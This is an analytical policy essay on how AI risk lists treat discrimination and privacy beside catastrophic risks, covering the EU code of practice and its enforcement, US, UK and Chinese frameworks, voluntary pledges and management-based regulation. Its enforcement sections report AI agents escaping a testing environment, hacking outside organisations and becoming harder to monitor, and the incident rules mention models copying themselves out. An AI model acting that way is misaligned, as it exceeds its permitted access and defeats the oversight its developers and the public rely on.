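| Version | Risks on the main list | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Main list, last of six | Not listed |
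| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Main list, fourth of five | On a second list of risks to consider |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Optional list | Optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | An example to consider | An example to consider |

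Discrimination moved from the code's required list to its optional list in the third draft, though some commentators date the change to the second. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still commits signatories to treating "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk. A week after the third draft came out, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described the move in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The confusion may come from the second draft's separate list of additional risks, which included several other risks to fundamental rights.

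Privacy was on that additional list and had never been on the main one. The law firm Latham & Watkins and the legal news site Mondaq both summarised the first draft's six risks, and privacy isn't among them. Critics of the third draft tended to mention discrimination and privacy together, although only discrimination had previously been required.

The wording on discrimination was already narrow. CDT Europe (2024) had asked the drafters to remove "large-scale", which might lead companies to neglect small minorities, and "illegal", because it is unclear how discrimination law applies to these models. The second draft kept both words and also excluded intentional misuse.

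The drafters also dropped the separate heading for automated AI research, but they moved the topic into the entry on loss of human oversight, and the final definition of loss of control still covers models that create or improve other models. They did not move discrimination into another required risk. The entry on harmful manipulation comes closest, with a mention of exploitation based on protected characteristics.

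### Two ways onto a company's list

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the final text, gives a risk two ways onto the list that a company must assess. CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation are on it automatically. The code calls these the specified systemic risks. For everything else, the company works through three steps:

1. It compiles candidate risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material.
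2. It analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. Three characteristics are essential, all from the Act's definition: the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Others merely count in favour, such as a risk that grows with a model's reach or is hard to reverse. Discriminatory bias is one of the possible sources.
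3. It decides which candidates are systemic risks stemming from its model.

Calling discrimination "optional" in the final text is therefore slightly misleading. Signatories have to consider discrimination, but they don't have to conclude that it is a systemic risk.

That conclusion depends heavily on the first essential characteristic. Suppose employers use a new model to rank job applicants, and it ranks women below equally qualified men. If much weaker models did the same, the model's developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities and stop assessing it. The developer could make this argument even if the new model had a hundred times as many users and so did far more damage.

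CDT replied that some bias comes from advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. This is a good counterexample to the idea that bias fades as models improve. But it may not meet the definition, since a risk can get worse in advanced models without being specific to them.

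Companies don't have to apply this test to the four specified risks, because the drafters settled the matter for everyone. This helped CBRN, because in 2024 a company could otherwise have pointed to the reassuring studies that NIST cited and argued that the risk hadn't yet arrived.

### What happens once a company identifies a risk

If a company does identify discrimination as a systemic risk, it must treat that risk much as it treats the risk from weapons. It must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must set criteria for an acceptable level of risk and hold back, restrict or withdraw a model that fails them. It must also keep monitoring the risk after release and report its work to the AI Office.

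Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model for that risk. A company can skip this outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the testing if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

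The one remaining difference is that the company must define measurable tiers of model capability for each specified risk, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. That flexibility makes sense for discrimination, which depends at least as much on where people use a model as on how capable it is. It also lets the company set itself an easier standard.

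A company thus takes on the whole set of duties if it identifies a risk and very few if it doesn't, so a company with too few evaluators has a reason not to identify one. The AI Office can partly check this, because each company must describe in its report on a model how it looked for risks of all five types. An official could ask why the company left out discrimination, but the regulator could then act only on a badly reasoned report, not on the discrimination itself.

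Outside evaluators are less likely to catch the omission. CDT complained that the third draft had them assess only the risks the company had already identified, with no duty to look for others. The final text also ties their work to identified risks.

Incident reporting doesn't depend on identification. Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report within a set time after they learn that their model was directly or indirectly involved in a serious incident:

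- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems.
- 10 days for a death.
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

A company that never identified discrimination as a systemic risk would still have to report within 15 days if its model led to a breach of such law. It would also have to consider the incident when it next compiled its candidate risks. This is probably the most useful duty left in the chapter for present harms.

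Its weakness is that the deadline starts only when the company knows about the incident. As the earlier hiring example showed, it can take records of some 1,700 applicants to detect a gap in acceptance rates, and the model's developer usually doesn't have the employer's records. The code also calls for signatories to make it easier for users and other firms to report incidents to them, but this helps only if those people have noticed the pattern.

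### Why the drafters narrowed the list

One of the drafters' reasons was legal. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs called a link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk. They asked the Commission to say openly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. They were also worried about how many models would fall into the Act's top group. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years.

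The other reason given in the third draft, according to CDT, was that the rest of the AI Act and the EU's separate laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets were better suited to the remaining risks. The second draft's considerations for choosing risks had already included whether a model's maker could meaningfully assess them. For example, an employer that buys a hiring tool decides which jobs to use it for and what score an applicant needs, and the developer of the underlying model may know neither.

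CDT went through the other laws and found gaps in each:

- Most of the AI Act's duties on fundamental rights apply to finished systems, and a product built on an advanced model can fall outside them. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage only the risks it can reduce through its own design or technical information, which doesn't help if the problem is in the model it bought.
- Data protection law may not apply to a model that regulators consider anonymous, and they decide that case by case.
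- Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act bind only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.

CDT also pointed out that the third draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in their data, but not to share that documentation with downstream firms. This seems to me its most damaging point, since the drafters were relying on those firms to find and fix the bias.

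Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for the engine, she argued, instead of certifying every vehicle built with it. The comparison works well for a stereotype that a model repeats in every product, but less well for bias that arises from how an employer uses the product. An engine test can't show which passengers a taxi driver refuses to pick up. The drafters had a fair argument for leaving bias that arises from use to other firms, but a weaker one for leaving them the model's own stereotypes.

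### Who made which argument

CDT made both of the central arguments on this subject, three months apart. In its submission on the first draft, CDT Europe made a version of the dilution claim. It argued that companies would prioritise whatever the code listed, and that money spent on CBRN risks, for which it saw little evidence, would come at the expense of better-documented harms. It considered loss of control too vague to evaluate. It was particularly concerned about small companies and open-source projects, which have less to spend. It also asked the drafters to rank the risks from least to most speculative, or to state that the order meant nothing.

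In the same submission, it asked for a longer list, with entries for child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance. That is consistent if weak evidence for an item, rather than the number of items, dilutes effort. But under the multitask model, a well-documented risk takes up staff time just as a speculative one does.

By March 2025, CDT was arguing that if discrimination was removed from the required list, companies would no longer have to define an unacceptable level of that risk, prepare for a decision not to release a model because of it, or get an outside assessment of it. This is the legitimation claim applied to present harms. CDT also said that the third draft removed all incentives to account for risks to rights. That is an overstatement, because incident reports cover infringements of rights whether or not a company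 has identified the risk.

In a joint letter, civil society groups also objected to the weaker treatment of fundamental rights, as did lawmakers in another letter. Their objections fit the legitimation claim too, because both groups assumed that a required place on the list is worth having.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, was closer to CDT's earlier position. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it objected to the four required risks, as it had objected to the list in the first draft. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting the technology years ahead.

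Part of this criticism is now out of date. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Cyber offence and loss of control now have documented cases. The distinction between speculative and proven risks lasted less than two years, which is a reason for caution about any list that admits only risks with a track record.

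*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, used the same argument about scarce resources for a different purpose. It opposed provisions that went beyond the Act because they would draw on finite resources for managing risk. The dilution argument was useful to people who wanted fewer duties in general, as it was to the drug companies that supported shorter lists of side effects.

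### Did the drafters settle on what nobody opposed?

The published objections do not match the changes to the required list. CDT Europe and Hugging Face both objected to the catastrophic risks, but CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control all stayed. Discrimination left the list, even though CDT Europe wanted to strengthen it.

But a few published objections are a poor sample of the feedback on the drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, as well as workshops with AI companies and meetings with member states. Opposition to the discrimination entry may well have come through those channels. The scholarly article *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give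 equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights, and describes the final text as a compromise.

A researcher with access to all the submissions could count the objections to each item and check whether those counts predict what happened to the items. Even if they did, the drafters could have dropped discrimination because they thought the Act's definition excluded it, regardless of the consultation responses.

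The timing doesn't help separate these explanations, because much else changed in the third draft. The drafters removed the performance indicators they had attached to each measure, made publication of safety documents the exception, and cut the number of commitments for the most advanced models from 19 to 16. The final chapter has 10. The drafters may have dropped discrimination partly to simplify the code overall.

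The drafts also can't show whether a longer list would have diluted companies' work, because companies weren't yet complying with any of them. The catastrophic risks stayed on the list after discrimination came off, so at that stage CBRN and loss of control didn't need a present harm beside them. They may have needed one earlier. The code's authority comes from the AI Act, a broad law whose definition of systemic risk covers both fundamental rights and public safety. Some of the Act's supporters may have backed it for that reason, though nobody has shown that any votes depended on it. If they did, the code resembles the amendment problem in vote trading, in which a package passes and later loses one of its parts.

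The specified risks did gain standing in the sense used here. Signatories must now run tests, set limits and file reports for loss of control, for example. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard for managing risk went far beyond what the industry was doing. It is harder to say how much of the required work the companies would have done anyway.

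### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200.

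Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies with models in the top group received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. Mätzler adds that the AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests.

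Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's questions to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Copyright infringement is a present harm, and it received attention in the first round. Copyright has its own chapter in the code, with its own duties, so it did not need a place on the list of systemic risks.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers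 those incidents.

By late November, the Commission was asking both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, called on the Commission to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The enforcement steps reported so far are all requests for information.

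These inquiries concern cyber offence and loss of control, which are both specified risks, and officials have not named discrimination as a subject. We would expect this difference between items on and off a required list if the legitimation claim were true. It is weak evidence, though, because regulators would pay attention to an AI agent that hacks another company under almost any list. The code does give officials particular duties to ask about.

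Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any company has used the open duty to identify discrimination or privacy as a systemic risk, because companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An example framework by the evaluation group METR (2025), based mainly on the code, covers the four specified risks plus any others a company identifies. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer concerned with catastrophic risks, so it shows how one group of specialists read the chapter, not what companies have done.

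CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* offers a little evidence about where signatories' attention goes. It describes the third meeting of the Commission's taskforce for signatories, where participants discussed how to forecast dangerous capabilities and how to write scenarios for harmful manipulation. Manipulation is probably the least well-defined of the four specified risks, and companies may have been working out how to assess it because it is on the list. One meeting isn't enough to establish that, and a later one could take up discrimination.

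Rights groups don't have to wait for companies to act, because the AI Office has opened a complaint tool. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that any person or organisation can use it to report suspected breaches within the office's exclusive remit. A group could complain that a company had left non-discrimination out of its candidate risks, which would test how much force the open duty has in practice.

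The laws that the drafters expected to deal with discrimination have been delayed. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, until 2 December 2027, nearly two and a half years after the final code was published. Some organisations that use these systems will then have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before putting them into service. The Commission is still collecting comments on the form for these assessments.

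The EU has acted faster on another harm that CDT Europe wanted on the list. The amendments that delayed the high-risk rules also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without the subject's consent. Putting that harm on the code's list would only have required about a dozen companies to assess it.

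## The record of other AI frameworks: what being listed has brought

Risks on the EU code's required list carry duties because a law backs the code. Most other frameworks have less force, so listing a risk in one of them may change nothing. If a risk gained legitimacy or a means of enforcement after being listed, it might have done so anyway because of an accident, an election or a more capable model.

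### Civil rights and weapons in one order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It covered weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI, making it one of the broadest combined risk lists any government has adopted. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government and share their safety test results. It also required agencies to write guidance on AI discrimination in hiring by federal contractors and in tenant screening by landlords.

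President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, a new order three days later directed his advisers to identify actions taken under the old one that conflicted with the new policy. The text in the Federal Register (2025) applies this review to all policies, directives, regulations and orders, so the revocation didn't automatically cancel everything Biden's order had started.

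| Part of Biden's programme | Main concern | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on large models and safety tests | Catastrophic risks | Lapsed |
| US AI Safety Institute | Catastrophic risks | Survived under a new name |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Both | Still on NIST's website in June 2026 |
| Rules for federal agencies' use and purchase of AI | Mostly present harms | New rules in April 2025 |
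| Labor Department guidance on AI in contractors' hiring | Present harms | Withdrawn in January 2025 |

The legal basis of each part explains much of this pattern. The reporting duty was tied to the order and lapsed with it, as AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* notes. The government announced the AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, a day after the order but created it inside NIST under older Commerce Department powers, according to ARI, an advocacy group. The institute therefore outlasted the combined list. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

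Protections against AI discrimination did worse, but they also lost ground outside Biden's order. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, published its main AI guidance in 2022 and 2023, before the order existed. The commission and the Labor Department's office for contractors both withdrew their AI guidance in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. In April 2025 Trump also told agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral-looking practices that have unequal results, which is how most algorithmic bias works. Sharing a list with weapons can't explain these losses. The anti-discrimination statutes still apply to AI systems, as they did before the order.

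It is harder to say whether the civil rights provisions helped get the rest of the order repealed. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The first complaint best fits the reporting duty, and the second presumably refers to the civil rights provisions. Combining the two in one order therefore gave opponents two reasons to dislike it.

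Trump could have cut the parts of Biden's AI order he disliked and kept the rest, as he did with a Biden order on cybersecurity in June 2025. That comparison suggests that the AI order's breadth made it more likely to be revoked, although the campaign promise to repeal it may have mattered more. A narrower subject did not guarantee survival either, since Trump revoked Biden's order on AI data centres in July 2025 after leaving it in place in January.

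### Government testing comes back without the list

Some of what the government lost in January 2025 returned in a weaker form. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Companies can decline, and the government gained no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The rest of the order is about cybersecurity and prosecuting cybercrime (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

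On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework for these tests. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Those break-ins may have hurried the tests along, but most of the public alarm about them came after the June order. Growing concern about what the models could do more likely explains the order, and that concern would have existed with or without any list.

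Outsiders can't yet judge what the tests involve. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, technology executives went to the White House to sign another voluntary framework, for regulating themselves (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*).

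So the administration still gave cyber offence some recognition after revoking the combined list. But Biden's order required developers to report, and under its successor reporting is voluntary.

### Topics that NIST has to remove

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its general framework for managing AI risk. The plan left the framework's other topics alone, so in this case political objections to some topics on a list did not extend to the rest.

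The change has been slow. More than a year later, in August 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. The generative AI profile, which covers both bias and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, also remained available. The instruction didn't mention the profile.

If NIST extended the instruction to the profile, it would most obviously remove the headings on information integrity and environmental impacts. Information integrity is the profile's most common tag, so removing it could have a large effect, though actions that also have other tags might stay. It is less clear what would happen to bias. The general framework lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST could delete every mention of diversity programmes without changing that.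 The instruction does not cover weapons.

NIST's new work leans towards security. In April 2026, NIST announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it was planning a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft guide to attacks on AI agents and ways to limit those attacks, with comments open until 18 December. Cybersecurity has been part of NIST's job for decades, so this work might have gone ahead under any president.

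The November draft calls the technology "super intelligence". Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that a September order directed agencies to use the term in new documents, while leaving older ones unchanged. An organisation that adopted the 2024 profile can therefore keep using it as written.

### Britain narrows an institute's remit

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

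If combined lists dilute attention, dropping bias should have freed staff for work on weapons. The government denied that the institute had much bias work to drop. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, argued in a statement to Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, made a similar point. They were not entirely right, because the institute had reported in February 2024 that AI models produced biased results in early tests. But if bias was only a small part of its work, dropping it can't have freed many staff.

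The institute did gain a new team on the day of the announcement to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, which is a present harm. The institute therefore still has a combined remit. The government now divides risks by whether they concern security, and a present harm can count as a security risk.

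Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance (ways to check that systems are trustworthy) and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The competition began in 2023 with up to £400,000, while the institute's predecessor started with £100 million. The two sums paid for different things, and testing advanced models is expensive, but the gap suggests that bias was a low priority in this part of government even before the institute changed its name.

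Critics still took the change seriously. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's language to other calls at the time for governments to be less risk-averse about AI. If ministers wanted to distance themselves from an unpopular topic, the renaming let them do so while the tests for weapons and cyberattacks continued, so the contested topic did not undermine work on the other risks.

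### A Chinese list with standards to follow

Like NIST's profile, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers a broad range of risks. It lists nearly 30, including political content, discrimination, job losses, weapons and loss of control, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator, published it. One of them, TC260, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI.

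The framework pairs its risks with countermeasures. It recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, and it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control. Chinese experts considered this a significant change from the first version, published a year earlier. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

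The framework is not binding, so its effect depends on whether standards follow. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The proposed grades depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Regulators could attach stricter controls to the most intelligent systems, and in this way the listing of loss of control could lead to a duty to address it.

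The second framework can't have caused China's national standard for the safety of generative AI services. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, only weeks after the framework appeared, but Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) shows that the authorities had issued it in April.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for AI companions that behave like people. The framework lists emotional dependence on such systems as a risk, which may have prompted the rules, but companion apps were already popular and causing alarm in several countries. No comparable rule on loss of control seems to have followed so far.

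Chinese regulation covered discrimination before this list put it alongside loss of control. Sheehan and Singer report that controlling political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary reasons. They don't expect those priorities to change. In the terms of the multitask model, a developer in China gets by far the largest reward for keeping forbidden political content out of its models' answers. If anything on the list draws effort away from loss of control, it is probably the control of political content, and removing discrimination from the list would do little to help.

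### Two voluntary agreements

If drafters settle on whatever nobody opposes, combined lists written by several governments should be especially weak, because each extra risk gives someone another reason to object. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, is one such list. It asks developers of advanced AI to devote attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves, as well as to bias, privacy and disinformation.

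Companies choose whether to follow the code. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published reports in which participating companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test for them and inform the public. This is a modest gain for every risk on the list, since a company that has to describe its tests for bias and weapons risks may notice that it lacks one of them.

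However, the reports are poor evidence that companies have changed their conduct. Companies describe their own conduct, and the large AI laboratories already had safety policies, so a good answer may describe tests they would have run anyway. There are also no reports from before the code to compare with. A better approach would be to follow one company's answers over several years and check whether its work on the risks it had neglected catches up with its work on other risks.

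If breadth weakened these texts, a shorter list should have produced a firmer one. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, has a shorter list, which names cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control but leaves out bias. Six countries and ten companies signed it on the first day, and it remained open to others, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies.

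Two of its promises are fairly firm. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The second promise goes further on loss of control than NIST's advice on deactivation.

Much of the rest asks little of the signatories. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this promise has little effect in a country without such standards. They also recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. The list of urgent topics varies between the published copies. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification, but the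 Canadian version doesn't.

The Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Leaving out bias was therefore not enough to get binding duties or to bring in the governments whose companies build most of the leading models. The need for voluntary consent seems to weaken these texts more than the number of risks they list. The Call is somewhat more specific than the Hiroshima code about shutting models down, but its shorter list may not be the reason, since by November 2026 its signatories had three more years of evidence about what AI agents could do, including a summer of break-ins.

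### State laws that leave bias out

Three American states have imposed enforceable duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risks, in laws that don't list bias. California's SB 53 already requires safety frameworks and incident reports, with penalties for violations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 by adding annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators can evidently regulate catastrophic risks without listing a present harm beside them. Earlier debates about bias may have made them more willing to regulate AI at all, as Tokson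 and colleagues would expect, but that wouldn't mean the risks must share a list. Bias didn't need a shared list either, since Illinois had passed a separate law in 2024 against employers' discriminatory use of AI.

### When one item becomes unpopular

Executive Order 14110 is the best evidence in these cases that a combined list can give catastrophic risks standing. It required developers to hand over safety results they could otherwise have kept private. But that duty lasted only about 15 months, and institutions with their own budgets and legal powers gave these risks more durable standing. The American and British institutes both kept testing for weapons risks after their governments had turned against bias as a topic. China's planned grading standard could become a second example once TC260 publishes it and regulators use it.

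The cases offer less support for the idea that combined lists help regulators enforce rules against present harms. American regulators can still act on a biased hiring tool under civil rights statutes decades older than any AI framework, but the guidance that would have helped them apply those statutes to AI is gone. NIST's profile, the Hiroshima code and China's framework give regulators no penalties to impose for bias. The order's guidance for contractors might have developed into something stronger, but it lasted less than a year.

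A contested item can endanger the rest of a list, though the danger seems to depend on how the list is built. Trump ended Biden's whole order with one signature, but in his Action Plan he told NIST to remove particular topics, and the British government dropped bias while expanding other work. In the three-bloc example, the first case corresponds to defeating the package and the other two to amending it. Drafters could protect the other risks by giving each its own legal basis and budget, as the American institute had. That would also make the contested item easier to remove, so people who care most about bias have a reason to prefer a list whose items opponents can't remove separately.

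## Reporting rules outside AI that cover many risks at once

Most AI frameworks are too new to show what companies do with a broad list of risks after several years, but some rules outside AI have a longer record. EU law requires large online platforms to assess several very different risks every year. US law requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about risks ranging from lawsuits to earthquakes. Large factories in the EU need permits that cover air, water and waste together.

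### One law or many

Legal scholars call a law omnibus if it applies one set of rules to many fields, and sectoral if it deals with a single field. Data protection is the standard example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to hospitals, banks, shops and almost anyone else who handles personal data. The United States has separate federal laws for medical records, credit reports, children's data online and video rentals. Congress passed the video rental law in 1988 after a newspaper published a list of films that a Supreme Court nominee had rented.

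Omnibus privacy laws leave fewer gaps than sectoral ones but are more ambiguous. A sectoral law can state precisely who may see a patient's file, but the US law on medical records mostly binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it may not cover an app that tracks someone's sleep. The GDPR, an omnibus law, covers the app from launch, but the developer has to interpret general principles such as fairness.

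For AI, the GDPR is a better guide to gaps in the law than to competition for staff. It covers many industries but one family of harms, whereas a combined AI risk list covers one industry and many kinds of harm. A data protection officer can move from a bank to a hospital and do much the same job, but an expert on biased hiring can't switch to assessing risks from pathogens.

### How a broad duty becomes a checklist

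A law that covers many risks can rarely prescribe a measure for each, so it often requires companies to work out their own. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish this approach from two older ones. Technology-based rules specify which filter a factory must install, and performance-based rules limit how much it may emit. Management-based rules require the factory to study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it.

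Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits industries where companies differ too much for one prescribed measure and where regulators struggle to measure results. Advanced AI meets both conditions. In a later chapter, also called *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Starobin (2020) add that companies may find cheaper ways to get the same result than a regulator would.

But if nobody can measure the result, it is also hard to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer note this ambiguity about what counts as good management and conclude that regulators have to get involved at several stages of a company's work, not just read its plan.

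Management-based rules can still change what companies do. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared factories in American states that require pollution planning with factories in states that don't. Factories subject to the requirement cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more, though the difference seems to have faded after about six years. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, also think these methods can help, but doubt that the gains are large or reliable enough for them to be the main tool of environmental policy.

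The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the best-known account of how such rules fail. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out what an employer had to do to comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how they responded. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which were visible signs of compliance whether or not they changed who got hired. Edelman argued that this happened because the law was ambiguous, constrained procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. In later work, Edelman argued that judges came to accept these offices and rules as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

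Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations worry about being blamed for a danger as well as about the danger itself, so their staff spend time on records that will defend a decision later. A longer list of risks probably makes this worse, because any item on it could go wrong.

Put together, these accounts suggest how a broad duty turns into a checklist:

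1. A law tells companies to assess a set of risks without defining a good assessment.
2. Each company's lawyers turn the duty into things they can prove, such as a section for every risk, a rating and a signature.
3. Companies and consultants copy each other's reports until one template looks normal.
4. A regulator with little time checks each report against the template.

The length of the list matters most at the last step, when an official reviews the report. An official with 40 days can spend ten days on each of four risks, but only two days on each of 20. Two days is enough to confirm that a section exists, but probably not to find out whether it is true.

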